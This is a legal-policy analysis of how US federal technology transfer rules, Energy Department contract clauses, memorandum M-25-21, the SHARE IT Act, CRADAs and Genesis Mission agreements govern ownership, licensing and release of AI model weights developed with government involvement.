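The department must refuse permission for certain categories of data, and it alone decides what belongs in them. One category covers data whose release would harm national security, but the clause explains this in terms of classified information, sensitive nuclear information and nuclear-related export controls, so a dangerous but unclassified AI model might not fit. Officials could more easily use the two very broad categories for data whose release would harm US industrial competitiveness or one of the department's own programmes.

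Permission comes with some pressure to sell. If the contractor can't show that it or its licensees are actively commercialising the software, the department can ask it to license another company, and can grant the licence itself if the contractor refuses. The contractor has 30 days to object, and can appeal. This is much like march-in, except that it covers copyright in software. If the contractor gives up on commercialising the software, the government gains the right to distribute it to the public and can ask for the copyright.

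All of this assumes that model weights can be copyrighted. If they can't, permission to claim copyright would have no effect on them, and it is unclear how the contractor could license weights that the government owns. The contractor would probably need a separate agreement with the department.

**Releasing software as open source.** Giving software away is easier for the contractor. It notifies the departmental programme that paid for most of the work, and if the programme does not object within two weeks, the contractor can claim copyright and release the software under an open-source licence. Some programmes approve all such releases in advance. If the programme objects, the patent counsel can still approve the release. The open-source provisions do not repeat the list of forbidden categories, but classification and export control laws would still apply.

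The 2000 text of the Department of Energy's *Rights in data-technology transfer* had no provision for releasing software as open source. The department proposed one in its *Acquisition Regulation* (2013), noting that its contractors had already started releasing software this way under interim guidance. By 2022 the department's advanced computing research office had a policy that all the software it funded "should be released as Open-Source".

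This is probably where existing rules would most encourage a laboratory to publish a model, because an official who does nothing for two weeks has in effect consented. But the shortcut only covers "computer software", and the clause excludes databases from that term. An operator that wanted an open-weight release would argue that the weights are software, while a department that wanted to withhold them could argue that they are a database. If the department won, the contractor would have to apply for permission and explain why it needed copyright to commercialise the weights.

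### Rules that tell agencies to share code and models

Some newer rules on sharing apply whether or not anyone has a patent. The one that comes closest to requiring an open-weight release is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It requires agencies to share their "custom-developed code—including models and model weights" across the federal government. This covers models that agencies develop or procure, but only "for AI applications in active use".

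Vought also told agencies that, where practicable, they must "release and maintain AI code as open source software in a public repository". This sentence mentions code but not weights. Since the memorandum has just described models and weights as a kind of code, the natural reading is that agencies should publish those too. But the sentence could also be read to exclude them, and an agency that didn't want to publish would surely prefer that reading.

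The exceptions would give a government AI project several grounds for not sharing. An agency doesn't have to share if a law, regulation or contract prevents it, or if sharing would create an "identifiable risk to national security", to public safety or to the agency's mission. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System", which roughly means a system for intelligence, weapons or military command, and it exempts most use of AI for basic and applied research. An agency could probably withhold an unfinished AGI because it wasn't yet in active use, and could then rely on the security exceptions after deployment.

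The memorandum appears not to cover contractor-run laboratories. It takes its definition of "agency" from an older statute, and according to a footnote, that definition excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including national defence laboratories. An Energy Department office that used a laboratory's model in its own work might still have duties under the memorandum, because the department is an agency.

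Congress made a similar but weaker rule in the *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act. Agencies must own their custom-developed code, store it in a public or private repository, and make it accessible to federal employees. They only have to publish the metadata (information about the code, such as the contract that produced it), not the code itself.

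The Act does not name model weights. It defines source code as "a collection of computer commands written in a computer programming language", which weights are not. But agencies must also store other key components, including "artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code". The code for running a language model is useless without the weights, so the weights could count as an artifact required to deploy it. Congress may not have intended this, since the rest of the list covers things like documentation and configuration scripts.

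The Act also has a broad security exemption. It excludes classified code and code meant mainly for national security systems, and its sharing requirements do not apply to code that intelligence agencies develop. An agency's chief information officer can also exempt code that export control rules prevent the agency from sharing. However, the Act has no general exception for dangerous technology. If a civilian agency trained an unclassified model, it might have to share the code with other federal employees unless it had another legal ground for withholding it.

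The SHARE IT Act is less of a concern for companies. It excludes commercial software, and Morrison & Foerster's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code* interprets it as covering only noncommercial software that the government alone paid for. A company that put some of its own money into a model could rely on that reading, although the Act's text also mentions any code "produced in the performance of a contract with an agency".

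It is less certain whether the Act covers software from contractor-run laboratories. A laboratory isn't an agency, because the Act uses the same definition of "agency" as the memorandum, but its software may still be code that a contractor produced for one. Agencies have been slow to comply. In August 2026, the government's list, *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories*, still marked AmeriCorps and the Army Corps of Engineers as "Not yet reported".

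### An example: one model, three developers

Suppose three teams each train the same unclassified model. The first consists of federal employees at a civilian agency. The second works for the operator of an Energy Department laboratory. The third works for an AI company, which splits the cost with the Defense Department under a contract that requires the company to deliver the weights. The company's model doesn't count as commercial software, and the defence software rules apply to the weights.

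| Who trains the model | Who controls the weights | Who could license them | Rules that favor sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees | The agency | The agency, by contract, but without US copyright to enforce | M-25-21, once the model is in active use; possibly the SHARE IT Act |
| Laboratory contractor | The government owns them, and the contractor can use them subject to security terms | The government; the contractor too, if it gets permission and copyright in weights exists | The laboratory data clause; possibly the SHARE IT Act |
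| Company with mixed funding | The company, though the government has a copy | The company, for any use; the government, for government work at first and for any purpose after five years | Few, though M-25-21 may apply if an agency uses the model |

The company's position is better than it looks in the table. Five years is a long time in AI, so the weights might have little commercial value by the time the government could release them freely. If the company persuaded the department to treat the model as commercial software, or to accept access instead of delivery, the government might never be able to release the weights freely.

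The laboratory's position gets more complicated if it takes an AI company's existing model and trains it further on government data, as it might well do. The company could deliver its original weights as "restricted computer software", which the government can use only in limited ways. The company would have to mark the weights properly, because the government is presumed to have unlimited rights if they carry an ordinary copyright notice without a statement that the work is unpublished.

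The laboratory clause depends on being able to separate old software from new. If the government modifies restricted software, the restrictions continue to apply only to the portions that came from the original. This works when engineers add new files to a program, but further training can change nearly all of a model's weights at once, so there may be no portion that came only from the company or only from the laboratory. The government could claim to own the new model because the laboratory first produced it under the contract, while the company could claim that every part of the model contained its restricted software. The clause doesn't settle which claim would be right, so the government and the company would need to agree on this before training began.

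## What must federal laboratories do to transfer technology?

Federal laboratories must keep a technology transfer office, staff it and report on its work, but the Stevenson-Wydler Act does not make them transfer any particular technology. Agencies and laboratory directors choose what to offer. The Energy Department puts more pressure on its contractors by making transfer a mission in their operating contracts and grading them on it. A laboratory's most specific obligation comes from signing a CRADA, which requires it to offer its partner rights to inventions from the work.

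### What the Stevenson-Wydler Act requires

The main provisions are in section 3710 of Title 15 (*Commerce and Trade*) of the U.S. Code. The section first gives the government a "continuing responsibility" to ensure full use of the results of its research spending. It then requires the government to "strive where appropriate" to transfer technology, but doesn't define when transfer is appropriate.

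In 1986, Congress made technology transfer a responsibility of "each laboratory science and engineering professional", as long as this is consistent with the laboratory's mission. Congress also required laboratory directors to ensure that transfer efforts count in a researcher's favor in job descriptions, promotion policies and evaluations. A researcher at a federal AGI laboratory who helped a company license a training method should therefore get credit for it, but the section doesn't provide credit for advising against such a license.

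When the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation reported the 1986 bill, it wrote that it did not intend this rule to make agencies change their job descriptions or formal evaluation forms. That is hard to reconcile with the rule's text, which explicitly mentions job descriptions, but it suggests that Congress did not expect the rule to change agencies' formal documents much.

The provisions vary a lot in strength:

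| Provision | Who has the duty | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a transfer office | Each laboratory | Firm |
| Give the office at least one full-time post | Laboratories with 200 or more technical staff | Firm |
| Pay for technology transfer | Each agency with a laboratory | Firm, but the funding only has to be "sufficient" |
| Report on transfer every year | Each agency with a laboratory | Firm |
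| Count transfer in favor of staff | Laboratory directors | Firm, though the Senate committee expected no new forms |
| Assess research for commercial uses | Transfer offices | Qualified, because it covers only selected projects |
| Transfer technology | The government as a whole | Qualified by "strive where appropriate" |
| Help with transfer | Each scientist and engineer | Qualified by the laboratory's mission |
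| Ensure full use of research results | The government as a whole | A statement of policy |

The firm duties are all administrative. An AGI laboratory could meet them without licensing anything if it opened an office, hired one person to run it, wrote a promotion policy that mentions transfer, and submitted a report showing no transfer activity. Section 3710 also gives companies no procedure for demanding a technology.

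### Offices, funding and reports

The transfer office's formal name is the Office of Research and Technology Applications. It looks for commercial uses of the laboratory's research, publicises what is available and helps outside users find it. Until 1986 the office had to assess every project with potential uses outside the laboratory. It now assesses only selected projects that the laboratory thinks may have commercial applications, so the managers of a secretive AI project could select very few. A laboratory with 5,000 scientists has the same minimum of one full-time post as a laboratory with 200.

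The original Act set aside 0.5% of each agency's research budget for technology transfer, although agencies could waive this. Congress replaced the percentage with "sufficient funding" in 1989. The only fixed percentage left is a levy for the Federal Laboratory Consortium, a network of laboratories that trains transfer staff and passes on enquiries. Agencies pay the Consortium 0.008% of their laboratory spending, or $80,000 per $1 billion.

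Laboratories have to deal directly with users, since the Consortium cannot take technology from a laboratory and pass it on. They can transfer technology only in line with their parent agency's policies. If an agency adopted a restrictive policy for AI models, its laboratories would have to follow it.

Agencies send their annual reports to the White House budget office. The reports list patent applications, patents, licences that earned royalties, the income from those licences and what happened to the money. They must also state how long each of those licences took, from the company's written request to the signature. Agencies can add anything else they consider relevant, but they don't have to list technologies they decided to hold back. A project that withheld a dangerous model would therefore look inactive in these figures.

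The reports would also be a poor way for Congress to keep track of AI, because they come out late. The Department of Commerce's *Annual Report Technology Transfer Approach and Plans FY 2024 Activities and Achievements* (2025) came out in July 2025, more than nine months after the fiscal year ended. The government-wide summary can take far longer. In November 2021, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal technology transfer successes continue to increase, NIST report finds* (2021) announced a new report on 11 agencies, with figures only through fiscal year 2017. A frontier model licensed this year could be obsolete before it appeared in such a summary.

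### The Energy Department's transfer clause

Contractor-run laboratories have these duties too, and the Department of Energy adds a technology transfer clause to their contracts. Under the department's *Contract clause*, officials must include the clause in every new or extended contract to operate a laboratory or a weapon production facility, meaning a plant that makes nuclear weapons or their parts. For those plants, officials replace "laboratory" with "weapon production facility" throughout the clause. Since the department gives even these plants a technology transfer mission, an AGI laboratory probably wouldn't be exempt from the clause just because it did national security work.

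The Department of Energy's clause, *Technology transfer mission* (2024), directs the contractor to transfer technology for the benefit of "U.S. industrial competitiveness". The department expects the contractor to use every mechanism it has, including licences, CRADAs, consulting, staff exchanges and research that outside customers pay for. The contractor can charge the department for the costs of patenting and marketing inventions, and of early demonstrations meant to interest companies.

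This is stronger than the Act's instruction to strive. The contractor must submit a transfer plan by 1 October each year. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the department, grades the contractor's transfer work in an annual appraisal. But the clause doesn't set a quota or name any technology the contractor must license.

The contractor has 60 days from the start of the contract to propose procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and the contracting officer then has 30 days to approve them or require changes. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the contractor also needs the officer's approval to license technology to its affiliates, so an AI company running the laboratory would need approval to license the laboratory's inventions to its parent company. The contractor must also notify the department before evaluating a proposal from one of its licensees.

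To provide fair access, the contractor mostly has to advertise. It must take all reasonable measures to give widespread notice of technologies that are ready for transfer, and of opportunities for exclusive licences or joint research. It does not have to advertise a specific application that an outsider thought of. A drug company with its own idea for using a laboratory's model could therefore approach the laboratory without triggering a competition, but the exception applies less clearly if the company wants the whole model.

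When the contractor licenses its rights in inventions, it must also consider the American economy. Where the stricter manufacturing rules do not apply, it considers whether the licensee will manufacture in the United States, or has a US business unit and will bring significant benefits to the country. If the licensee is under foreign control, the contractor considers whether the foreign government gives Americans similar research and licensing opportunities and protects their intellectual property. The contractor needs the contracting officer's approval to license to a company that fails these tests.

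The laboratory keeps most of its licensing income. The contractor shares some of the money with inventors and must spend the rest of what the laboratory keeps on research, development, technology transfer and education. If net income from patents exceeds 5% of the laboratory's annual budget, the contractor pays 15% of the excess to the Treasury. For example, a laboratory with a $2 billion budget that earned $300 million from patents, after expenses and payments to inventors, would send $30 million to the Treasury and keep $270 million. Only patent income seems to count towards the threshold, so fees for a model licensed as software might not.

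Any company that takes a licence must agree to indemnify the government and the contractor if a resulting product injures people or damages property, except where the contractor was negligent. This gives the company a financial reason to be careful with a risky model, and it gives the laboratory less to lose by licensing one. However, the company might not be able to pay all the claims after a major AI accident.

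The Department of Energy's data clause exempts software that a laboratory releases as open source from the rules on indemnity and on preference for US industry. If model weights count as software, a laboratory could publish them worldwide with fewer of these conditions than it would attach to a licence for one American company.

Nonprofit contractors can also opt out of some rules by paying for their own patenting and licensing of inventions they own. A variant of the clause exempts that work from the rules on fair access, US competitiveness, indemnity and royalties, but not from those on conflicts of interest and national security.

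The national security rule applies only to technology that is classified or contains certain sensitive nuclear information. The contractor needs the contracting officer's approval before transferring such technology. The department then considers whether commercial use would "enhance or diminish" US security interests, and tries to decide within 60 days. An unclassified AI model with no nuclear information would not go through this review, even if it could help people attack computer networks. The contractor would only have to check that the transfer complied with export controls and other applicable law.

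### How a CRADA works

Section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets a laboratory contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to a CRADA, but not money. The partner can contribute any of these, as well as money.

Federal laboratories don't have to sign CRADAs. In 1986 the Senate committee called the powers to do so "permissive" and wrote that a director may reject any offer. But it wanted laboratories that did sign to move quickly, because it thought businesses lost interest while they waited for an agency's headquarters to approve a deal. President Reagan's 1987 executive order then told agency heads to delegate this power to laboratories with federal staff. A CRADA involving a frontier model could therefore start with a decision by a laboratory director rather than a cabinet secretary.

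A laboratory's director first chooses a partner. The director must give special consideration to small businesses, and preference to business units in the United States that agree to manufacture resulting products substantially in the country. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director considers whether the foreign government allows Americans to make similar agreements. The director doesn't have to consider how safely the partner handles powerful technology.

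Employees with a stake in the partner must not take part in the deal. At Energy Department laboratories, this covers anyone who owns part of the company, has a close relative who does, or is discussing a job with it. AI companies often recruit from one another and from universities, so the rule on job discussions could exclude some of the people who understand the model best. The contracting officer can let an employee take part if the financial interest is too small to matter.

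The agency then reviews the agreement. At a laboratory with federal staff, the agency can reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or demand changes. If it does nothing in that time, the agreement can go ahead. A contractor-run laboratory normally has to wait for approval, though the agency is supposed to answer within 30 days and can waive the review. An agency that rejects a CRADA must explain why in writing.

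The Energy Department's contractors usually have to provide statements on how the project would affect the laboratory's programmes, any related intellectual property that they know the government owns, and fair access. They can get approval in advance for routine types of work. The department has no standard requirement to assess the risks of the technology itself.

The partner in a CRADA can keep title to anything its own employees invent alone, and the government normally gets a free licence. If a laboratory employee makes or helps to make an invention under the CRADA, the laboratory must give the partner the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use agreed in advance. The laboratory can also assign the patent to the partner.

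This option is the one place where the CRADA statute really compels a laboratory to transfer technology. A director can refuse to sign a CRADA, but after signing can't withhold a joint invention from the partner because it turned out to be dangerous, at least not under this section. How much the partner gets therefore depends heavily on the agreed field of use. An AI company with an option covering "drug discovery" would get far less from a breakthrough in training methods than one with an option covering "machine learning". The option applies only to inventions, so the partner would have to bargain separately for the model weights.

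In exceptional circumstances, the government can require a partner with an exclusive licence or assigned title to license the invention to others. It can do this if licensing is necessary to meet health or safety needs or federal requirements for public use, or if the partner broke its promise to manufacture in the United States. Non-use is a ground for march-in under Bayh-Dole but not for compulsory licensing under a CRADA, so a partner that left a hazardous technique unused would be less likely to be forced to license it under a CRADA than under an ordinary research contract.

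Under a CRADA, the laboratory can never disclose the partner's trade secrets. It can also protect new data from the research for up to five years if the data would have been a trade secret had it come from the partner. This protection lets the laboratory refuse to release the data under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records. Model weights trained under a CRADA could probably get this protection.

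In 2021 Congress let agencies extend the protection to a total of up to 30 years if they find that the information could reasonably need the extra time "to reach commercialization". An agency that wanted to keep AGI weights confidential for safety reasons would have to show that the weights needed longer to reach the market, which would be hard to argue if the model was ready to use. It would do better to rely on classification or some other exemption.

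A company that can pay for a whole project might not want a CRADA. The Energy Department's clause directs laboratories to tell partners who expect to pay nearly the full cost that other agreements are available. For these agreements, the department has standing waivers that let the sponsor have the patent rights. An AI company might therefore get more of the intellectual property by paying the full cost itself instead of sharing it with the government.

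### How agencies license their own inventions

Different rules apply when the government owns an invention, usually because a federal employee made it. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic and foreign protection of federally owned inventions*, agencies are "authorized", but not required, to patent and license such inventions. The regulations in eCFR's *Licensing of Government-Owned Inventions* go slightly further, directing agencies to make inventions available "as deemed appropriate in the public interest" and to notify the public of those on offer.

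Every applicant for a licence must submit a plan to develop or market the invention, along with information showing that it can carry out the plan. A full application covers the investment the company expects to make, its technical and financial resources, and the fields and places where it wants to use the invention. The agency must keep the plan confidential. Companies that want to use or sell the invention in the United States normally have to agree to manufacture it there.

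The agency can grant a nonexclusive licence without announcing it. For an exclusive one, it must give at least 15 days' public notice and consider any comments. Section 209 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* then sets these tests:

| Test for an exclusive licence | How it might apply to an AI training method |
|---|---|
| Exclusivity is a reasonable and necessary incentive for investment, or otherwise promotes public use | Hard to meet if companies could adopt the method cheaply |
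| The public will benefit, and the licence is no broader than necessary | The agency could limit the licence to one field |
| The company commits to putting the invention into practical use within a reasonable time | Easy for a leading AI company |
| The licence will not tend to substantially lessen competition | Doubtful if one of a few leading companies gets a large advantage |
| For inventions with foreign patents or applications, US commercial interests abroad will benefit | Depends on where the company plans to sell |

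Small businesses get first preference if they are at least as likely as other applicants to bring the invention into use. Few small businesses could train a frontier model, so the preference might not help them much with a method that is only useful at great scale. The competition test looks more important, and it could lead an agency to license the method to several AI companies. That would prevent a monopoly but also give more companies access to the method.

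The public benefit test is the most natural place to raise AI safety. An agency could reasonably decide that the public would not benefit from a careless company having exclusive use of a dangerous method. But the statute ties public benefit to the applicant's plans and ability to bring the invention into use, and an official could read the test as limited to those factors. The test doesn't apply to nonexclusive licences.

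Agencies can also add any lawful conditions they consider appropriate to protect the public, such as testing before release or limits on who may use the resulting model. However, the standard terms promote use of the invention. A licensee must carry out its development plan and keep the invention's benefits reasonably accessible to the public, or the agency can terminate the licence. The standard grounds for termination do not include a finding that the invention is dangerous, although a licensee that broke an agreed safety condition could lose its licence. An exclusive licence must also let the agency require the licensee to grant sublicences to meet health or safety needs.

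### How staff leave to start companies

A researcher who wants to start a company around laboratory technology needs permission to do outside work and a licence to the technology. In 2022, Congress made both easier to get at the Energy Department's laboratories. Section 19312 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets laboratory directors offer entrepreneurial leave. An employee can take full leave and return to the same or a comparable job within three years, or take partial leave. Directors must also set up a quicker way to license the technology the employee is working on.

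The programme is for "energy and related technologies" relevant to the department's mission. Congress may not have been thinking of general-purpose AI, but the department now funds AI for science on a large scale, so a director could probably approve leave for an AI start-up.

Contractor employees can also keep their jobs while they work for a start-up that licenses laboratory technology. Section 19313 of the same title requires them to disclose the work and get approval first. They can't use their position to give the start-up an unfair advantage, or use laboratory equipment for it unless the start-up has a CRADA or similar agreement. A founder could not train the company's models on the laboratory's supercomputer in the evenings, but the company could negotiate for computer time like any other partner. The arrangement must also comply with the department's research security policies.

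Founders who want exclusive rights face an extra check. The contractor needs the contracting officer's approval before it transfers ownership, or grants an exclusive license or an option for one, to a current employee, someone who left within the past two years, or a company in which either is a principal. The clause doesn't set criteria for this decision, but it appears under conflicts of interest, so the officer would mainly look for favoritism.

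The contractor can hold shares in a spin-out. When its operating contract ends, the contracting officer can require it to transfer those shares, along with the laboratory's patents and licences, to the next contractor or the government. The contractor therefore can't count on keeping its stake in a successful AI company after the contract ends.

Federal employees must assign the inventions they make at work to the government, and the 1986 Act left the ordinary conflict of interest laws in place. But a laboratory can let current and former employees help to commercialise their own inventions if agency standards allow it. The Senate committee's bill also let an agency give an invention to the employee who made it if the agency did not plan to patent it or move it into the private sector. The committee meant this for inventions with little commercial potential, and an agency that shelved a training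 method for safety reasons would have to be careful not to treat it the same way.

These rules cover jobs, inventions and licences, but not what a founder remembers. Engineers who have trained a frontier model know a lot that they could use without a licence, although secrecy laws or confidentiality agreements might stop them from using some of it. Otherwise, a group of researchers could leave and build a competing model with investors' money, and they might not need the transfer office's approval.

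### An example: a company asks for a frontier model

Suppose a nonprofit runs an Energy Department laboratory, and its staff train an unclassified frontier model under the operating contract, without a CRADA. The nonprofit owns the patent on a new training method, and the government owns the code and weights. An American AI company asks for an exclusive licence to all three. Assume for simplicity that the weights count as software and that copyright covers them.

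The request goes to the laboratory's transfer office, which works out who owns what. Several people then have a say:

| Decision | Who decides | Main criteria | Does AI safety come into it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the technology legally leave the laboratory? | The contractor, or the contracting officer if it is classified or sensitive nuclear information | Export controls, and US security interests in the officer's cases | Only where the danger falls under one of those rules |
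| Can the contractor claim copyright in the code and weights? | The department's patent counsel | Commercial plans, and harm to security, US industry or the department's programmes | Not by name, but a harmful release might damage a programme |
| Have other companies had a fair chance? | The contractor | Widespread notice | No |
| Should the company get a licence, and on what terms? | The contractor | Benefit to the US economy, conflicts of interest and indemnity | Only if the contractor raises it |
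| Does the deal need special approval? | The contracting officer | Ties to the contractor or recent employees, and weak benefits to the United States | No |

None of the listed criteria directly concerns whether people could misuse the model or whether it might act against its users' intentions. The contractor could still refuse a licence because of these risks, since the clause doesn't entitle the company to one. The contractor could also keep the weights and offer access to the model over the internet. But someone at the laboratory would have to raise the issue, and the department grades the laboratory on how well it transfers technology.

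The patent counsel seems to be the most useful check on the code and weights, but a patent lawyer might not know much about AI risks and would probably need advice from elsewhere in the department. The nonprofit could license its patented training method even if the patent counsel refused to let it license the model.

If federal employees had trained the model, the agency would own the patent and apply the tests in section 209. It would publish a notice before granting an exclusive licence, and it would have to consider any objections an AI safety organisation sent in. The weights are not an invention, so neither the tests nor the notice requirement would apply to them. The agency could negotiate a separate deal for the weights, and the public might not hear about it until afterwards.

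Each Energy Department laboratory must have an ombudsman to whom a company can complain if it does not get its licence. The ombudsman is a senior person outside day-to-day licensing who helps settle disputes with outside organisations. The ombudsman can suggest mediation and reports complaints to the department every quarter, but the clause gives the ombudsman no power to order a licence. At the federally staffed laboratory, the company could appeal to the head of the agency over the patent licence. If the agency granted the licence, the safety organisation could not appeal, because the regulations allow objectors to appeal only if they might lose a chance to commercialise the invention themselves.

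## What rules already apply to AI models built under the Genesis Mission?

Most of the existing rules on who gets models from the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program for science, favor sharing. A 2025 statute requires the department to give scientists access to some of the models. The department's sample agreements pass this duty on to the companies and universities that build the models. One version commits these partners to publishing the weights, while another lets them withhold a high-risk model. Officials setting up a government AI project could easily start from the same agreements, although Genesis models are much narrower than an AGI would be.

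### The duty to provide models to scientists

Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending law of July 2025, requires the energy secretary to have the national laboratories work with US industry to prepare the Energy Department's scientific data for AI training (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The secretary must also start "seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering" that use the data. The resulting models "shall be provided to the scientific community through the American science cloud".

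This is much firmer than the Stevenson-Wydler Act's instruction to "strive where appropriate". The section doesn't let the department decide that sharing a particular model would be inappropriate, and it has no exception for dangerous capabilities. But it defines the cloud as a system that complies with "applicable legal, regulatory, and privacy standards", so classification and export control laws should still apply.

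In other ways the duty is narrow. It covers only models from the seed efforts, and its stated purpose is to speed up research on new energy technologies. The section doesn't define "scientific community" or mention model weights. The department could probably comply by letting approved researchers use a model on government computers, without giving anyone a copy.

The department seems to have roughly that in mind. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* describes a secure platform that connects models, data and computing across the laboratories and includes a service for accessing models. Science teams are already using early prototypes, but the department still writes about what the platform will do "once deployed", so a model could be ready before the platform is. The statute's definition of the cloud also includes academic and private cloud programmes, so the department might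 be able to use one of those in the meantime.

Congress provided $150 million for this work, available until 30 September 2026. Under general budget law, the department can't make new commitments with the money after that date, though it can still pay for earlier ones. It must still share models that the money paid for. But the statute probably doesn't require it to share a model that it now starts with other funds.

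On 8 October 2026, eight days after the deadline, the department announced $159 million in new awards for the second phase of Genesis projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). This round alone was larger than the whole section 50404 appropriation, though some of the money may have come from it.

The statute also places few direct obligations on companies. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the section as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. A company that trains a Genesis model has to share it only if its agreement with the department requires it to.

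Congress didn't define "self-improving". It may have meant models that learn from the results of new experiments. In AI safety, though, the term usually describes systems that make themselves or their successors more capable, which many researchers consider one of the most dangerous things an AI could do. If a Genesis project produced such a system with this money, the statute would require the department to provide it to scientists.

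### What the executive order requires

President Trump launched the Mission in November 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Section 5(c) requires the energy secretary to set up ways for agencies to collaborate with outside partners, through CRADAs or other agreements, and to ensure that these partnerships protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit".

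The order then requires the secretary to write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on using data and sharing models. The secretary must also establish "clear policies" on protecting trade secrets and on the ownership, licensing and commercialisation of intellectual property from the Mission, including innovations from "AI-directed experiments". Finally, the secretary must vet outside users and set strict security rules for them, including compliance with classification and export controls.

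None of this requires the department to license or publish a particular model. The secretary could apparently satisfy the order with a clear policy that some models must stay inside the government. But the order is written on the assumption that commercialisation will happen. The secretary must report to the president every year on, among other things, "any technology transitions or commercialization activities". Like agencies' annual transfer reports, this report doesn't have to mention models that the department withheld.

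Section 5(c) has no deadline, though the order sets deadlines for other tasks, such as 60 days to propose a list of scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the computing platform. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that wanted a licensing policy could not sue to get one.

The department has carried out part of section 5(c). It published standard agreements in July 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have published a separate intellectual property policy. The agreements settle many of the questions such a policy would, but only for the projects that use them. They don't set a general policy for models that a laboratory builds on its own. Their patent terms also don't address AI-directed experiments, which could matter a lot because an invention that an AI system conceived may not be patentable.

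### The terms of a Genesis award

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions within six weeks for a $293 million Genesis funding call in March 2026. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) appear to be for this call. They are templates, so the final terms can differ.

These are other transaction agreements, so the department could have written its own patent terms. It chose to copy the Bayh-Dole terms, including the government licence and march-in rights. A company would therefore not avoid those conditions by signing one of these agreements.

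The department also made some terms stricter. The Bayh-Dole Act's duty to manufacture in the United States applies to companies with exclusive US rights. The Genesis terms extend it to the award winner and everyone who gets rights in the invention, unless the department agrees that US manufacturing is not commercially feasible. If the winner breaks this rule, the department can take title to every invention made under the agreement without paying for it. A company that used a Genesis training method in a foreign data centre might break the rule if training a model counts as manufacturing.

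The agreements define an "AI Artifact" to include datasets, code, prompts, outputs and "models (including architectures, parameters, and weights)". Because this definition names weights, which older contract clauses don't, officials can tell which terms apply without first arguing about whether weights are software or a database.

The duty to share is in the agreement's list of deliverables. If the project includes building a model, the team must provide it to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud. The parties also fill in how they will deploy the model in line with section 50404. The template doesn't limit these terms to models funded under section 50404, so the department can use it to extend the duty to other models.

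In one version of the agreement, the department pays a fixed amount for each milestone after accepting the work. A company that built a model but refused to share it could lose that payment. Under this version, either side can also end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so a company that thought its model was too dangerous to share could probably give up the money and leave. The department might still have rights in anything the company had already delivered.

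The team must certify that it has the rights to run the model on the cloud, including rights to any existing model it built on. This could be awkward for a team that wanted to start from a leading company's closed model, because the company would have to let the team run a version of it on a government platform, even if outside researchers never got a copy of the weights.

### How long a team can keep its weights confidential

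Each award comes with either open or proprietary data rights. With open rights, the government can use and publish everything the team delivers, and the department encourages the team to publish its results too. With proprietary rights, the team can mark its prepared data and its model as protected for a period the department authorises. When that period ends, the government gets unlimited rights and can publish the material.

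The sample data use agreement, a contract between a laboratory and its partner, sets the confidentiality period at five years. If a team produced its weights on 1 January 2027 and marked them properly, the government would have to keep them confidential until 1 January 2032. Five years is probably long enough for a scientific model, since newer models will have replaced it by then. It might be too short for an AGI, because a model can lose most of its commercial value and still be dangerous if misused.

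The team can still provide a protected model through the cloud. Researchers could use it there while the weights stayed on a secure server, so the duty to share is compatible with the right to confidentiality.

Before signing, every team must also submit a plan for managing and sharing its data. The plan must list the software, datasets and models that the team will release under an open-source arrangement, and give "a specific justification" where the terms will depart from the standard definition of open source. The Department of Energy accepts security, business confidentiality and US competitiveness as reasons for limiting data sharing. In separate guidance for Genesis teams, it also recognises that some data will be non-public or restricted. A team could thus justify secrecy fairly easily but, unlike a team planning to publish, it would have to explain itself.

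The reporting requirements put a little more pressure on teams to transfer their technology. Teams list their technology transfer activities in progress reports, and the summary in their final report must discuss the actual or planned benefits for "the commercial sectors".

### Who owns a fine-tuned model

Many Genesis teams will probably fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on specialised data. The laboratory and its partner can choose between three ways of dividing the result:

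| Option | Who owns the new weights | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whoever did the fine-tuning | The licence terms of the original model still apply |
| B | Both, jointly | Each may need a licence to the other's earlier technology |
| C | The partner owns the weights for the specific task, and the laboratory owns the architecture and training code | Each gets a free licence for government purposes and for work on the project |

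These options largely avoid the problem that arises under the laboratory data clause, where both sides could claim a model that one started and the other finished. But an owner may not be free to use its model however it wants. If a laboratory fine-tunes an AI company's closed model under option A, it owns the new weights but can use or distribute them only as the company's original licence allows. The company's licence for the project is revocable and doesn't cover use of the original model after the project ends, so unless the laboratory negotiated a longer licence, it could own a model that it had no right to run.

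An AI company that supplies the starting model would therefore keep a lot of control, even if it let the laboratory own the result. This might reduce the pressure on a state AI project to publish, since the company would usually want to keep its model secret. It would also make the government dependent on a company whose interests could change.

The partners then choose who deploys the model. If the company leads, it gets a free, permanent licence to deploy the model in the United States, and can distribute copies to the public. The department and the laboratory can also use the model, but for two years after the project ends, they can't give non-public material to anyone outside the government except support contractors who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

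If the laboratory leads, it and the department get the deployment licence. The company can keep using the model but can't distribute it to anyone except its own support contractors, and this restriction has no end date. Officials who wanted to control an AGI would presumably prefer this arrangement, since it leaves the company with much less to sell.

Both arrangements are written for a model that someone will deploy. The partners could negotiate different terms, but the template has no ready-made option for keeping a model inside the laboratory.

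### Holding back a dangerous model

Unlike most technology transfer documents, the data use agreement deals with AI risk directly. It defines high-risk AI as systems whose misuse or failure could materially affect safety, security, critical infrastructure, biosafety or national security. The partners can restrict access to such a model or decide not to release it publicly.

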